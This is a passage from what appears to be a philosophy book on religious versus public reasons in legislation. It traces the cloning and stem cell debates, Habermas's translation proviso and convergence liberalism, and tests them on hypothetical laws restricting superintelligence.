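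Kass and Callahan (2001) complained that few people had noticed the cloning decision because everyone was arguing about funding for stem cell research. Bush settled that argument for a time in a televised address on 9 August 2001. He allowed federal funding only for research on existing stem cell lines, so that taxpayers would not pay for the destruction of more embryos. He called human life a sacred gift from the Creator, and also discussed the medical promise of the research and the doubts of scientists and ethicists.

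Bush's policy was less coercive than a ban, since scientists with private money could continue their research. Refusing a grant does not punish anyone, and citizens who think embryos are human beings have a particular reason to object to paying to destroy them. But if the policy's supporters were wrong about embryos, it still harmed people. Janet Rowley, a geneticist on the Council, argued that limits on federal funding had kept scientists from finding out whether embryonic stem cells could treat diabetes or Parkinson's disease.

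In 2005 and 2006 Congress debated a bill to fund research on surplus embryos from fertility clinics. Tom DeLay, the Republican majority leader, told the House that an embryo was a distinct human organism that directs its own growth, and added that Abraham, Muhammad and Jesus had all once been embryos. George based his argument on the same biological claim, which listeners could assess without any religious belief. The reference to Jesus might have moved Christians, but the argument did not depend on it.

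Bill Frist, the Republican leader in the Senate and a heart surgeon, agreed that life begins at conception. He said this was consistent with his faith but also "a fact of science". He still supported the bill. Orrin Hatch, a Mormon senator who opposed abortion, supported embryo research too, because he thought human life required a mother's womb. So legislators who shared a faith, or even a belief about when life begins, could vote on opposite sides.

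The Senate passed the bill by 63 votes to 37 in July 2006. Bush vetoed it the next day, his first veto, and the House voted 235 to 193 to override him, short of the required two-thirds majority. Bush said that the bill crossed "a moral boundary that our decent society needs to respect". This explanation mentioned decency and not God, but it could satisfy only citizens who already accepted the boundary.

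### The wisdom of repugnance

Kass had a more direct answer to people who demanded reasons against cloning. In a passage quoted by Econlib (2009), he called repugnance "the emotional expression of deep wisdom, beyond reason's power fully to articulate it". His examples included incest between father and daughter, even with consent, and eating human flesh. He argued that nobody can fully explain why these acts are horrible, and that this does not make anyone distrust their horror at them.

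He also noted that the people who found cloning revolting included "believers and atheists". Repugnance is therefore less sectarian than a religious doctrine, but it is still not a public reason. Other people's disgust gives a scientist who feels none nothing to examine, much like hearing about Saul's vision on the road to Damascus. More reports of the feeling help only if there is some reason to think it reliable.

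Disgust has often misled people. Many white Americans once found interracial marriage repugnant, and judges and legislators treated that feeling as a reason to ban it. Critics described in BioEdge's *Yelping at the yuck factor* add that disgust evolved to protect people from dangers such as spiders, so it is a poor guide to new technology. Kass conceded that revulsion is not an argument, and that people now calmly accept some things that once revolted them.

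Kass's appeal to disgust is more persuasive as advice about where to look for harms. If most people recoil from a practice, they may have noticed a harm that they cannot yet describe, and a committee should try to find it. Kass tried to do this, and his claims about identity and the making of children to order can be judged without relying on disgust. By the same standard, widespread horror at building a greater mind would be a reason to investigate superintelligence. It would justify a ban only if the investigation found grounds that people who did not feel the horror could assess.

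### Whether dignity is religion in disguise

Critics made a similar complaint about the word "dignity". The philosopher Ruth Macklin, who had defended human cloning to the 1997 commission, argued in a medical journal in 2003 that "dignity is a useless concept". *Dignity as recognition respect* quotes her view that it "means no more than respect for persons or their autonomy". She criticised the President's Council for using the word without giving a test for when someone's dignity is violated. She suspected that religious writings, especially Catholic ones, helped explain its popularity.

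The psychologist Steven Pinker went further in "The Stupidity of Dignity", his 2008 review of a volume of essays on dignity that the Council had published that year, partly in answer to Macklin. Pinker argued that ideas of dignity vary between times and places, that people readily give up some dignity for better health, and that tyrants and religious authorities use the idea to justify repression. He accused the Council of promoting a religious agenda, noting that many contributors worked for Christian institutions. But the philosopher Daniel Dennett, a well-known atheist, had also contributed, and one cannot tell from an author's employer whether an argument has a theological premise.

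Macklin's claim works for some of the Council's concerns. If a cloned girl suffers because everyone expects her to repeat her mother's life, a legislator can cite the suffering without mentioning dignity. The claim works less well when nobody's autonomy is violated. *Human Dignity as a Component of a Long-Lasting and Widespread Conceptual Construct* gives the example of voluntary slavery. If respecting people only means respecting their autonomy, selling oneself into slavery does not violate anyone's dignity, a conclusion few people except some libertarians would accept. Making a child to order raises the same difficulty, because a child who does not yet exist has no choices to override. People who think it wrong even when the child is happy are relying on an idea other than respect for autonomy.

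That idea could still be a comprehensive doctrine, since secular ideas can be comprehensive too. Whether it is one depends on what is supposed to give human beings their dignity, and members of the Council had different answers.

George answered in his 2002 statement without mentioning God. He argued that consciousness and intelligence come in degrees, so if human worth came from them, more intelligent people would have more of it and their rights would override other people's. In his view, human beings can be equal only if their worth comes from the kind of being they are, and an embryo is already that kind of being. Rawls had offered an alternative in *A Theory of Justice*. He held that people count equally once they have a minimum capacity for a sense of justice, just as all points inside a circle are equally inside it. He included infants because they will normally develop this capacity,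 which makes it harder to explain why embryos should not count.

Meilaender wrote in 2002 that, as far as he could see, his view of the embryo was not based on his religion, although his religion taught him to care for the weak. In the 2008 volume he suggested that the equal dignity of people with unequal abilities is easier to understand if they all stand in the same relation to God. This gives Pinker's suspicion some support. But citizens can treat equality as a political value without agreeing on its basis, and Rawls's theory depends on their doing so.

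George's argument implies that people who base human worth on intelligence would have to accept that a superintelligence was worth more than they are. Supporters of a ban could use his argument to reject that conclusion without relying on theology. But it would not give them a reason to forbid the machine, since human beings would keep their dignity whatever else existed. To justify a ban on the basis of human dignity, they would have to show that the machine threatened people's rights or equal standing, or rely on a claim about humanity's proper rank.

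### Whether bioethicists misuse Rawls

Pinker thought religion had too much influence on bioethics. Holm (2025) argues in *Policing the borders of bioethics*, a paper in the philosophy journal Diametros, that many bioethicists unfairly exclude religion and misread Rawls to do so.

Holm's main charge is that bioethicists apply Rawls's rule inconsistently, using it to screen out religious arguments but not the utilitarian, Kantian or libertarian ones it also excludes. He quotes an author who admits in a footnote that such theories are sectarian too but sets the point aside "in the interests of simplicity", which Holm calls hypocritical.

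Holm also thinks bioethicists misapply the rule. In 2018 Udo Schüklenk, who edited the journal Developing World Bioethics, announced that he would publish fewer exclusively religious articles and described bioethics as a field of public-reason arguments. In Holm's view, Rawls's rule does not apply to professors analysing a concept. Others have applied it to doctors who refuse, for religious reasons, to take part in euthanasia. Holm compares such a doctor to a walker crossing private land under a law that gives everyone a right to roam. Legislators needed public reasons to create the right, but the walker may use it for a religious reason, such as visiting a holy spring, without explaining herself to the landowner.

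Some of his examples are less convincing. He says people may cite the Bible on how to divide health care resources because this is not a constitutional essential. But Rawls's rule also covers basic justice, and who gets necessary treatment could easily be a matter of basic justice. Schüklenk also has a defence that does not rely on Rawls. He was willing to publish religious work that mattered beyond one religion's followers, and an editor may reasonably want articles that most readers can use.

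Holm is right about the inconsistency, but correcting it would not help a religious majority pass the theological ban. He would keep the rule for public policy and apply it to every doctrine. Religious scholars would be included only in the discussions before legislation, where Holm thinks excluding them does practical harm. In a country where many voters find religious arguments persuasive, a bioethicist who has never studied those arguments will be bad at answering them.

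The 1997 commission mostly avoided the errors he describes. Its members questioned theologians, published their disagreements and refused only to make theology the sole basis for a law. They also admitted that no secular theory could persuade everyone.

### How long safety can justify a ban

The 1997 commission could justify a ban by the danger of cloning, a reason everyone could accept, but only while the danger lasted. A permanent ban needed a further moral argument, and citizens disagreed about all the available ones. The Council's unanimous vote for a permanent ban partly hid this problem. Gazzaniga voted for it although he disagreed with most of the report's moral reasoning. His reasons were that cloning was dangerous, probably years away and "simply an odd concept", and these would not obviously justify punishing anyone if cloning became safe and ordinary.

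The Council tried to justify a permanent ban on safety grounds alone. Its members argued that nobody could ethically find out whether cloning was safe, because the first attempts would be experiments on children. More than 90 per cent of cloned animal pregnancies had failed, and many of the animals born alive were deformed or ill. Dresser added that even good results in other species would not guarantee good results in humans. The argument relies on an ordinary rule of research ethics, so it needs no doctrine about procreation. But it could have been used to stop the first IVF birth, which was also an experiment on a child. The argument is convincing while the animal results are terrible, but it weakens as they improve.

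The same argument could prolong the safety moratorium on superintelligence. If engineers could learn whether such a system was controllable only by building one, and a failure would be irreversible, the test would be too dangerous to allow. Tests on weaker systems would play the role that animal experiments played for cloning, and legislators would have to decide how far to trust them. The moratorium might then last for generations on safety grounds alone, but it would have to end if researchers found a reliable way to establish control without taking that risk.

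The commission's proposed ban on cloning would have lapsed after a few years unless its supporters won another vote, whereas the model safety moratorium has no expiry date, so its opponents would have to make the case for ending it. An expiry date protects researchers from a ban that stays in force only because nobody reconsiders it, but it also gives a religious majority a chance to renew the law for religious reasons after the danger has passed. The commissioners wanted an oversight body to report on the science and the ethics before each law expired, so if the technology had been found safe, legislators would at least have had that finding before them when they voted on renewal.

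## Germany's embryo debate and Habermas on translation, 2001–2006

In 2002 the German parliament decided that scientists could import embryonic stem cells only if the cells had been produced abroad before 1 January of that year. The rule ended, for a time, a dispute between researchers and churches that had also drawn in Jürgen Habermas, the best-known German philosopher of his generation. Habermas did not write as a believer, but he thought secular citizens could learn from religious arguments if somebody restated them in terms that did not presuppose the faith they came from. He called this translation, and he tried it himself on a verse from Genesis.

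### The dispute over imported cells

Germany's Embryo Protection Act of 1990 made it a crime to use a human embryo for any purpose except its own preservation, so German scientists could not do the research that Britain began to license under its own 1990 Act. Habermas (2003), in *The Future of Human Nature*, notes that German legislators had also banned therapeutic cloning, surrogate motherhood and preimplantation diagnosis, in which doctors test an embryo of about eight cells for hereditary disease before deciding whether to place it in the womb. But the German Act did not cover stem cells already taken from embryos in other countries.

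In 2001 Germany's main research funding body argued for research on early embryos, citing a realistic chance of new treatments. It added that society had crossed the Rubicon by accepting artificial insemination and was unlikely to turn back. Habermas replied that the prediction might be right, but that earlier decisions are not a moral reason to go further. President Johannes Rau warned that there would be no stopping point once people began to distinguish life worth living from life not worth living. The dispute did not follow party lines, since Chancellor Gerhard Schröder, a Social Democrat like Rau, sided with the researchers.

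Catholics and Protestants claimed basic rights for an egg fertilised outside the womb. This put their case in the language of the German constitution, whose first article protects human dignity. Habermas saw this claim as a translation of the belief that God made human beings in his own image. The English version of a speech he gave that October calls this attempt at translation "unfortunate". The German text, which the event's organisers published with Reemtsma's *Laudatio* (2001), more mildly calls it perhaps premature.

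A majority of the National Ethics Council recommended allowing stem cell imports under restrictive conditions. A minority rejected any use of embryos for purposes that did not serve the embryos themselves, and argued that protecting embryos also had symbolic importance for everyone who cannot speak in their own defence. Parliament followed the majority in the Stem Cell Act of 2002. The Act allowed imports only of cells produced before a cut-off date, so nobody abroad would have a reason to destroy an embryo to supply a German laboratory. President Bush had chosen a similar date the previous summer, but his restricted only federal funding, while a German scientist who imported newer cells could go to prison.

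The compromise suited citizens who wanted the research but felt uneasy about where the cells came from. It is harder to justify to anyone with a firmer view. Someone who believes embryos have a right to life will think the researchers profit from a killing whenever it took place, while someone who believes embryos have no moral standing will see no reason to refuse newer cells. Habermas similarly thought the council's conditions were plausible only to people who did not regard the research as "quite kosher". In 2008 parliament moved the cutoff date to 1 May 2007, which gave scientists reason to hope it would move again.

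### Respect without rights

Habermas thought the long argument over abortion had misdirected the embryo debate. One side described an early embryo as a set of cells and the other as a potential person with basic rights. In his view, every attempt to find a description all citizens could accept had failed. He considered the naturalist's claim that moral status begins at birth no more scientific than the religious claim that it begins at conception, and he thought development is so continuous that any line in between looks arbitrary. He concluded that a state that must be neutral between worldviews should not write either description into law.

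Habermas proposes distinguishing human dignity from the dignity of human life. Human dignity in the strict sense belongs to persons who can hold one another to account as equals, and it gives them rights that nobody may weigh against other goods. The dignity of human life calls for respect before birth and after death, but it does not amount to a right to life. As an example, he cites a new burial law in the state of Bremen, under which dead foetuses would no longer be treated as waste but would be buried in unnamed collective graves. Bremen's legislators thought people owed a foetus more than disposal, but not the same funeral as someone who had lived.

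Citizens who believe that an embryo has a right to life will not find this neutral. Habermas's view that a child becomes a person in the full sense only after birth, when she enters a world of people who talk to her, is a contestable philosophical one. He allows that critics may find a metaphysical bias in it, but says the state would still have to refrain from taking sides. Sandel's objection applies because a state that permits people to destroy embryos has already taken a side on whether embryos have a right to life.

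### Growing up designed

Since he saw no way to settle the embryo's status, Habermas asked instead what it would be like to grow up knowing that another person had chosen some of one's genes. His target was "liberal eugenics", in which parents rather than governments select children's traits. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People can treat one another as free and equal only if each can see herself as the author of her own life.
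2. To see herself that way, a person needs a beginning that no other person controlled. Birth has always provided one, because chance decides how the parents' chromosomes combine.
3. Parents who programme a child's genes put their own intentions into that beginning.
4. The child cannot answer those intentions. She can argue with her upbringing and revise what it made of her, but she cannot argue with her genome.
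5. Parents should therefore not design a child to suit their own preferences.

Habermas makes an exception for treating disease. If a genetic change would spare the child an extreme evil that practically anyone would want to avoid, parents and doctors may presume she would have agreed to it. The second step draws on the political philosopher Hannah Arendt, who thought people can begin something new because each was once a new beginning. She called this "natality".

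Defenders of liberal eugenics ask why parents may pay for tutors, special camps and even growth hormones but not for better genes. Habermas answers them with the fourth step, but this answer is weaker than it looks, because a woman can leave a genetic gift for music unused but cannot undo a childhood spent at the piano. Habermas himself raises a doubt about the second step. People got used to the ideas of Copernicus and Darwin, and they might learn that someone had designed their genes and say "so what?" He concedes that he has only grounds for caution, not a conclusive moral argument.

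Habermas bases those grounds on what he calls an ethics of the species, a shared picture of what human beings are, which people need before they can treat one another as responsible equals. He thinks the great religions and the humanist traditions converge on a minimal version of it. If they do, his argument comes close to a public reason, though a transhumanist who would gladly redesign human beings does not share the picture and would see it as one more comprehensive doctrine. Habermas had come across forecasts that intelligent robots would replace human beings. He was unsure whether they were serious predictions or "a feverish imagination", and used them only as examples of technology that could unsettle this picture.

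### Genesis in secular terms

Habermas gave the religious counterpart of this argument in "Faith and Knowledge", his speech accepting the Peace Prize of the German Book Trade. According to Friedenspreis des Deutschen Buchhandels' *Jürgen Habermas*, the ceremony took place in St Paul's Church in Frankfurt on 14 October 2001, about a month after the attacks on New York and Washington. He argued that if secular societies translate religious ideas, they can take them over without destroying them. His example was Genesis 1:27, "So God created man in his own image", which people had been quoting in the embryo debate.

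| The verse, as Habermas reads it | Secular counterpart | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
| God, who is love, makes human beings who are free like him, so that they can return his love. | Love requires recognising oneself in another person, and freedom requires that people recognise one another. | God's love, and any duty to return it |
| Human beings resemble God but are his creatures, so they are not his equals by birth. | Human beings are one another's equals by birth. | Reverence for a creator |
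| God forms human beings in a way that enables and obliges them to be free. | Someone who shapes another person's genes to his own taste makes her depend on him and threatens her freedom. | God's authority over human life |

Most of the argument depends on the last row. A believer can believe that God made her and feel no less free, because God stands above all human beings and made them for freedom. But if a fellow human being takes God's place, she depends on someone who ought to be her equal. Habermas says that people "need not believe in theological premises" to understand this. He ends by asking whether the first person to fix another's nature at his own discretion would not destroy the freedoms that equals by birth share.

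The translation keeps the objection to designing people and still bases it on equality. But the churches used the image of God to defend embryos that researchers would destroy, and the secular version protects the adult who grows from a designed embryo. An embryo that dies in a laboratory never becomes that adult. Habermas therefore has only an indirect argument against stem cell research, that it accustoms people to treating human life before birth as material and so prepares the way for designing children. A bishop who accepted the translation as a full replacement would have given up the embryo's own claim to life.

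The secular version also depends more on the consequences. If designed children grew up feeling as free as anyone else, and other people treated them as equals, it would be much weaker, but someone who thinks that designing people usurps God's place would have no reason to change her mind.

Habermas thought that translating religious ideas into secular language can lose some of their meaning. He admired Kant for turning divine commands into moral duties that bind unconditionally, but found Kant's secular version of radical evil less convincing. When sin became mere culpability, he said, "something was lost". People who ask for forgiveness also wish they could undo the harm, and no court can do that. Nor can anyone compensate innocent people murdered in the past, and those who have lost the hope of resurrection feel its absence.

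Habermas probably did not need the verse to find his secular argument, since he had already set out his worries about designed children on secular grounds in a lecture at Marburg in June. An atheist can assess the argument without relying on the Bible, which counts in its favour as a public reason. But the earlier lecture also weakens the example as evidence that secular societies need religion to discover such arguments. Habermas could still say that the verse expresses the difference between being created and being designed better than philosophers had.

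### Free speech outside, secular reasons inside

The speech opened a subject that occupied Habermas for nearly two decades and led, as Schmidt, in *Jürgen Habermas und die Religion*, recounts, to a monumental history of philosophy. By 2006 he had turned translation from something a philosopher might do into a rule for citizens. In *Religion in the Public Sphere* he divides political life into two areas. The first is informal and includes the press, churches, associations and conversations among citizens. The second consists of parliaments, courts, ministries and administrations. The rule has three parts:

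- In informal debate, people may defend a law in purely religious language and need not add anything to it.
- In the institutions, only secular reasons count. Parliament's rules should even empower its president to strike religious justifications from the minutes.
- The translation has to happen before an argument reaches parliament, and secular citizens must help with it.

Habermas lets ordinary citizens offer religious reasons without secular ones because he accepts much of Wolterstorff's objection. A devout person draws on her faith in every part of her life and may be unable to base her political convictions on anything else. Many citizens also lack the knowledge or imagination to find secular equivalents for their religious reasons, and nobody can have a duty to do what they cannot do. A state that protects religious ways of life should not require believers to separate their public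 and private identities. It also has an interest in hearing from them, since a secular society might otherwise cut itself off from sources of meaning that it cannot easily replace.

Habermas does not extend this freedom to officials. He argues that a democratic decision needs both an equal vote and fair deliberation beforehand. If a religious majority refuses to offer reasons that the losing minority can follow and evaluate by its own standards, it violates the second requirement even if it counts the votes correctly, and majority rule "turns into repression". Habermas thinks Wolterstorff overlooks this in allowing legislators to rely on religious arguments.

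### The difference from Rawls

*Inclusion and accountability in the public sphere* presents the rule as an attempt to keep what liberals and their religious critics each get right. Compared with Rawls, Habermas is more lenient towards voters and stricter with legislators. Under Rawls's proviso, a senator may quote scripture first and give public reasons later. Habermas wants somebody to supply the secular reasons in advance and lets the presiding officer enforce this. He overstates the contrast outside parliament, since he describes the proviso as applying to churches and other associations, whereas Rawls leaves sermons and newspapers outside the public political forum. The larger change is that Rawls asks voters to think of themselves as legislators, while Habermas does not require them to have any secular reason for what they support.

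This puts an elected politician in an awkward position. Her supporters may have chosen her because she promised to forbid something that God forbids. Habermas requires both candidates and officeholders to give secular reasons, so she should not have defended the promise in the religious terms that won their votes. Once in parliament, she must find a secular case for the ban, which may have meant nothing to them. If she doubts that case, she is like Rick, the voter who defended a law with arguments he did not believe.

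The usual reason for restricting officials does not explain why voters should be exempt. Jakobsen, in *Moderate Inclusivism and the Conversational Translation Proviso*, quotes the philosopher James Boettcher, who argues that religions have different texts, teachings and methods of interpretation, so citizens cannot expect one another to share religious standards for judging political claims. That is as true when citizens vote as when their representatives do, and voters also help decide whom the state will coerce. Habermas could reply that one voter has little power and that somebody will check the result, but that would leave a few hundred politicians responsible for all the justification of laws.

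### What secular citizens owe

Habermas recognises that believers have had to adapt more than unbelievers. They have had to relate their faith to rival religions, accept the independence of science, and find religious grounds for giving secular reasons priority in politics. To even out the burden, he asks secular citizens to give up the belief that religion is a relic of premodern times. He thinks people who hold that belief will tolerate believers much as they would preserve an endangered species, and will not listen to what they say. He wants secular citizens to be open to the possibility that a religious contribution contains some truth, and to help put that truth into words everyone can assess.

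The philosopher Cristina Lafont thinks this asks too much of secular citizens. Her example, as Jakobsen reports it, is the debate over same-sex marriage. Secular citizens may believe that the religious case against it is wrong. Lafont sees no reason why they should open their minds to its possible truth, when they could take part just as seriously by objecting that the proposed law treats people unequally. If they have to pretend to be open, the duty makes them conceal their real opinion.

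Habermas answered that secular citizens may go on disbelieving every religious teaching, as long as they do not rule out that religious speech contains traces of a moral intuition that people have lost or repressed. Jakobsen accepts this but observes that it leaves little of the duty. Citizens must not dismiss an argument merely because it is religious, but they cannot be required to search every religious argument for hidden truth. He suspects that Habermas sees religion as either fundamentalism or inspiration, though conservative views on the family may be neither.

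The reply shows that Habermas does not demand insincerity, because a person can look for something she does not expect to find and say openly that she doubts it is there. Rawls required the same openness of anyone who argues from another person's faith. But Habermas excuses believers from giving secular reasons partly because some of them cannot. A convinced naturalist may be equally unable to take religious claims seriously, yet Habermas does not excuse her from doing so. He grants that the state cannot produce the attitudes his rule presupposes, and that it is not for philosophers to decide whether people who lack them have failed to learn something. Given these concessions, it is hard to blame either the believer or the naturalist.

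### Whether parliament should strike religion from the minutes

Some critics object to the filter itself. Jakobsen lists Maeve Cooke, an Irish philosopher, with Eberle and Wolterstorff as thinkers who would let religious reasons into the institutions. He and Kjersti Fjørtoft have proposed a middle course they call moderate inclusivism. It keeps religious reasons out of statutes, constitutions and courtrooms but allows them in parliamentary debate, because legislators debate before a law has its final form.

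Jakobsen's main argument is about equal treatment. Parliaments tolerate plenty of secular speech that is controversial or hard for outsiders to accept. If an atheist may explain her philosophy and a populist may rail against immigrants, it is arbitrary to silence a member who cites her faith when calling for poverty relief. Habermas could extend the ban to every controversial worldview. He agrees with Wolterstorff that secular worldviews should not count either, and that people often fail to notice them. But Jakobsen thinks that giving a presiding officer the power to strike out all such statements would threaten free speech.

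Jakobsen would replace the filter with a duty to give a nonreligious version of a religious argument if, and only if, a fellow legislator asks for one. Suppose a Christian member defends a generous asylum policy as love of one's neighbour. Her colleagues may understand her, and some may restate her point to themselves in terms of human rights without noticing. If nobody asks for a nonreligious version, Jakobsen sees nothing uncivil in her not giving one. In case every member shares the same faith, he adds a duty to consult religious and cultural minorities, who can then make the request.

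Jakobsen's rule is fairer than censoring the minutes, and it saves legislators from translating what everyone already understands. But it depends on the right person being present to ask for a translation. The people a law would punish are often not in the chamber, and it is unclear whether a duty to consult minorities would cover a handful of scientists whose laboratories the law would close. The rule also requires a speaker only to attempt a translation, which leaves open what she should do if she fails.

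Unlike Habermas, Jakobsen would apply the same duty to citizens who argue about coercive laws in the press or on television. A preacher who goes on national television to demand a law, and refuses to give any nonreligious reason for it, is willing to impose his religion on everyone who watches. He can provoke as much distrust as a legislator who does the same in parliament.

### How much gets through

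Jakobsen responds to the worry that some believers cannot comply by arguing that few political positions rest on doctrine alone. He cites the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who, much like George, thinks the Christian case against abortion rests mainly on the continuity of human development. Jakobsen's other example, the Sunni scholar Yusuf al-Qaradawi, is less convincing. Al-Qaradawi held that abortion is an offence against a complete human being once the foetus has received a soul. Jakobsen counts this as a moral argument that doesn't appeal to revelation, but an unbeliever cannot find out when a foetus receives a soul and so cannot assess the argument's most important step.

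Waldron describes the religious part of the case against abortion as a "disciplined insistence" on taking that continuity seriously, in light of what faith teaches about the preciousness of life. If he is right, a translator could preserve every step of the argument and still lose the reason its supporters give it so much weight. This matters for lawmaking because a reason must be both intelligible and strong enough to justify coercion. Jakobsen also adopts Waldron's point that religious speakers are not always trying to justify a law. A minister who condemns torture in religious terms may want to rouse her own congregation or explain where she stands. A clerk who struck out her words would then be removing a statement she never offered as a reason for legislation.

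In *Razón pública, religión y traducción*, Ungureanu (2013) considers translation a minority phenomenon at best and finds Habermas's picture of it too rationalist. In his view, religious imagination more often changes how people see a problem than supplies a claim to restate in secular language, and it does so inside political institutions as well as outside. He compares Habermas with Joseph Ratzinger, the cardinal who debated him and later became Pope Benedict XVI. Both spoke of putting religious ideas into secular language, but Ratzinger wanted the result to stay faithful to Christian revelation, and he urged Catholic legislators to vote according to their religious conscience.

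A standard can be right even if few people meet it, but Habermas offers translation to believers as compensation. They may say what they like in public because others will translate the best of it for parliament. If hardly anyone does so, believers are free to speak but have little influence on what parliament considers.

### The three model laws

The safety moratorium and the self-government ban could both be introduced in parliament as currently worded, because their rationales are secular. Habermas's translation rule is much less useful for judging whether either rationale is strong enough to justify prison sentences.

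Supporters of the theological ban could preach it, march for it and vote for it without offering a secular reason, but their representatives could not enact it with its present rationale. Under Habermas's rule, the president of the chamber could strike that rationale from the minutes. Under Jakobsen's, any member could ask for another. Secular citizens would have to help look for a secular reason. The argument about designed children would not work as it stands, because it protects the one who is designed, which here would be the machine. If no secular reason were found, Eberle would still let the majority pass the law, while Habermas would regard it as repression.

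The theory also helps religious opponents of superintelligence when they are in the minority. In his 2001 speech, Habermas said that secular majorities must not decide such questions before hearing opponents who feel that the decision violates their faith. The majority should treat the objection as a reason to delay and ask what can be learned from it. A parliament about to license a superintelligence would have to hear these opponents even if it expected to learn nothing, but it could then go ahead.

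A referendum would expose a gap in Habermas's rule, because his filter sits between the public and the institutions. Voters who enacted the theological ban directly would bypass it, each using a freedom he grants them. He could still call the ban illegitimate, since he also says that any enforceable decision must be justifiable in language open to all citizens. But no parliamentary debate would take place in which anyone could demand a secular reason, and the first official able to ask for one might be a judge.

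## Justification without shared reasons, 2009 to the present

Rawls and Habermas want laws to rest on reasons that a believer and an atheist can both accept. Gerald Gaus and Kevin Vallier, two American philosophers who began writing together on religion and law in 2009, think a law needs less agreement than that. On their view, known as convergence, a law is justified if each citizen has a sufficient reason for it, even if they share none.

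The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the idea with a trade. Someone with apples and someone with bananas can swap because each wants some of both, and neither needs to know why the other likes fruit. Similarly, two citizens of different faiths may each find support for the same law in their own scriptures.

Convergence therefore needs a weaker test of what counts as a reason. Philosophers distinguish three tests:

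- A reason is intelligible if others can see that it is justified for the person who holds it, by that person's own standards.
- It is accessible if they can see that it is justified for that person by standards common to everyone.
- It is shareable if they can see that it is justified for every citizen by common standards.

Vallier requires only that reasons be intelligible. An atheist can see that a papal teaching gives a Catholic a reason to oppose a law, given what the Catholic believes about the pope. An outburst or an irrational demand would not meet this standard. Gaus also sets a standard. He considers what each citizen would believe after a "respectable amount" of good reasoning from her own values, rather than what she believes now.

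If religious reasons can help to justify laws, citizens have no general duty to leave them out of politics. Gaus and Vallier therefore reject Rawls's duty of civility. They instead limit religious majorities by requiring that a law be justified to everyone it coerces.

### Ranking the model laws

Gaus imagines each citizen comparing every proposal with having no law on the subject. A law is eligible only if every citizen ranks it above no law. *Does Public Reason Undermine Social Justice?* (Lister 2011) reprints one of Gaus's examples, in which four citizens consider four proposals. Two citizens think one proposal is worse than no law, and another citizen thinks the same of a second proposal, so two proposals remain. The citizens disagree about which of these is better, but they all prefer either one to no law. Gaus concludes that they have reason to accept whichever one a vote or some other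 reasonable procedure selects.

Four citizens might rank the three model laws as follows.

| Citizen | Ranking, from best to worst |
|---|---|
| Believer | Theological ban, self-government ban, safety moratorium, no law |
| Worried secular citizen | Safety moratorium, self-government ban, no law, theological ban |
| Committed democrat | Self-government ban, safety moratorium, no law, theological ban |
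| Cautious technologist | Safety moratorium, no law, self-government ban, theological ban |

Only the safety moratorium is eligible. The technologist would rather have no law than a permanent ban, because she wants to build superintelligence once scientists know how to control it. Everyone except the believer ranks the theological ban below no law. The believer accepts the moratorium because it at least postpones the offence to God. Under convergence, this reason counts as much as the secular citizen's fear of an accident.

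Without the technologist, the self-government ban would also be eligible, and it would beat the moratorium by two votes to one. The believer's religious convictions would then decide the result. Gaus's theory permits this because all three remaining citizens prefer either law to no law.

The secular citizen ranks the theological ban below no law, even though the two permanent bans forbid the same act and would protect her equally well from an accident. She must think that living under a state that punishes people for offending God is worse than running the risk, perhaps because she fears what that state would forbid next. If she cared only about which laboratories the law closed, she would have her own reason to accept the theological ban, and the democrat might too. Rawls and Habermas reject the theological ban because of its rationale. Under convergence, it fails only if somebody ranks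 it below no law, and the technologist would do so even if it never mentioned God.

### A veto without a mandate

If the group also includes an optimist who ranks having no law first because he expects superintelligence to cure diseases, none of the proposed laws is eligible any longer. He thinks even the moratorium is worse than having no law.

The optimist's reason could also be religious. In the cloning debate, Rabbi Dorff argued from a Jewish duty to heal. If the optimist believed this duty required building superintelligence quickly, his religious reason would defeat a safety law that everyone else accepted. A religious reason can therefore be enough to defeat a coercive law, but it is enough to justify one only if every citizen shares it.

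The believer has the same power over other laws. If the government proposed a special tax to pay for superintelligence, she could defeat it because she thinks the project offends God, but she could not stop others from pursuing the project with their own money.

Critics raise the empty set objection, which is that the set of eligible laws may be empty if every citizen has a veto. Gaus replies that people usually prefer an imperfect rule to none. A libertarian may dislike a property system with high taxes but would still prefer it to having no enforceable property rights. This reply works for property because almost everyone needs some system of ownership, but it doesn't work for the optimist, who wants no restriction on superintelligence.

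Billingham, in *Convergence liberalism and the problem of disagreement concerning public justification*, argues that citizens also disagree about which laws are publicly justified. If the state enforces a law that some of them do not believe is publicly justified, it imposes other people's judgment on them, which convergence was supposed to prevent. If it may not enforce such laws, it will have few or no laws left to enforce.

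### Whether "no law" is neutral

Giving every citizen a veto seems fair if having no law simply leaves people alone. Gaus relies here on a presumption in favour of liberty. In the philosopher Stanley Benn's words, "the burden of justification falls on the interferer". Benn imagined a man splitting pebbles on a beach. Nobody has grounds to complain, so the man doesn't need to justify carrying on, but anyone who stops him owes him a reason.

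*How not to argue for the presumption of liberty*, an article in the philosophy journal Inquiry, argues that this example shows at best something trivial about cases where only one moral concern matters. A company building superintelligence is a different case, because if it loses control of the system, people who never agreed to the project could be killed. They therefore have grounds to complain before anyone interferes with the company.

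The state also uses coercion when there is no ban. Lister points out that property depends on the state's threat to use force against people who invade it. If the worried secular citizen broke into the laboratory to switch off the machines, the police would arrest her, using force to protect a project that she thinks may kill her.

Gaus (2010), in *Coercion, Ownership, and the Redistributive State*, says that people without a law can still avoid chaos by coordinating through social practices. Companies might agree on safety standards and mostly keep to them. That may be enough when one person's misconduct does limited damage. With superintelligence, though, a single company that ignored the standards could endanger everyone, and without a law nobody could compel it to stop.

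One could reverse the default, so that nobody may build superintelligence unless every citizen has reason to permit it. The worried citizen could then veto the permission, just as the optimist could veto the ban, so if the public includes both, the side favored by the default wins.

The reversed default would also help the believer too much. She could refuse permission because she believes God forbids the project, and would keep refusing even after scientists had proved it safe. The country would then have, in effect, a theological ban that no legislature had passed.

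A better answer treats serious danger as a kind of interference. Larmore and Nagel apply public justification to private coercion as well as the state's, and some theorists extend it to social structures that leave people little choice. If exposing people to a serious risk of death also needs justification, the company has to justify its project to the people it endangers. Once scientists show that the danger has gone, this reason for stopping the company no longer holds and the presumption of liberty applies again. The argument therefore supports the safety moratorium but neither of the permanent bans.

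It still leaves a dispute about what counts as serious. Driving a car exposes other people to some risk of death, and nobody could live under a rule that forbade all such risks. The optimist would compare superintelligence to cars, and the worried citizen would compare it to an untested weapon. Convergence offers no neutral way to choose between these views, because each person may have reached theirs after a respectable amount of reasoning.

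*Justification, coercion, and the place of public reason* discusses the related problem that giving a veto to deeply illiberal citizens such as Qutb would leave their victims unprotected. The optimist is not a persecutor, but his veto could leave other people just as unprotected.

### How large a question to ask

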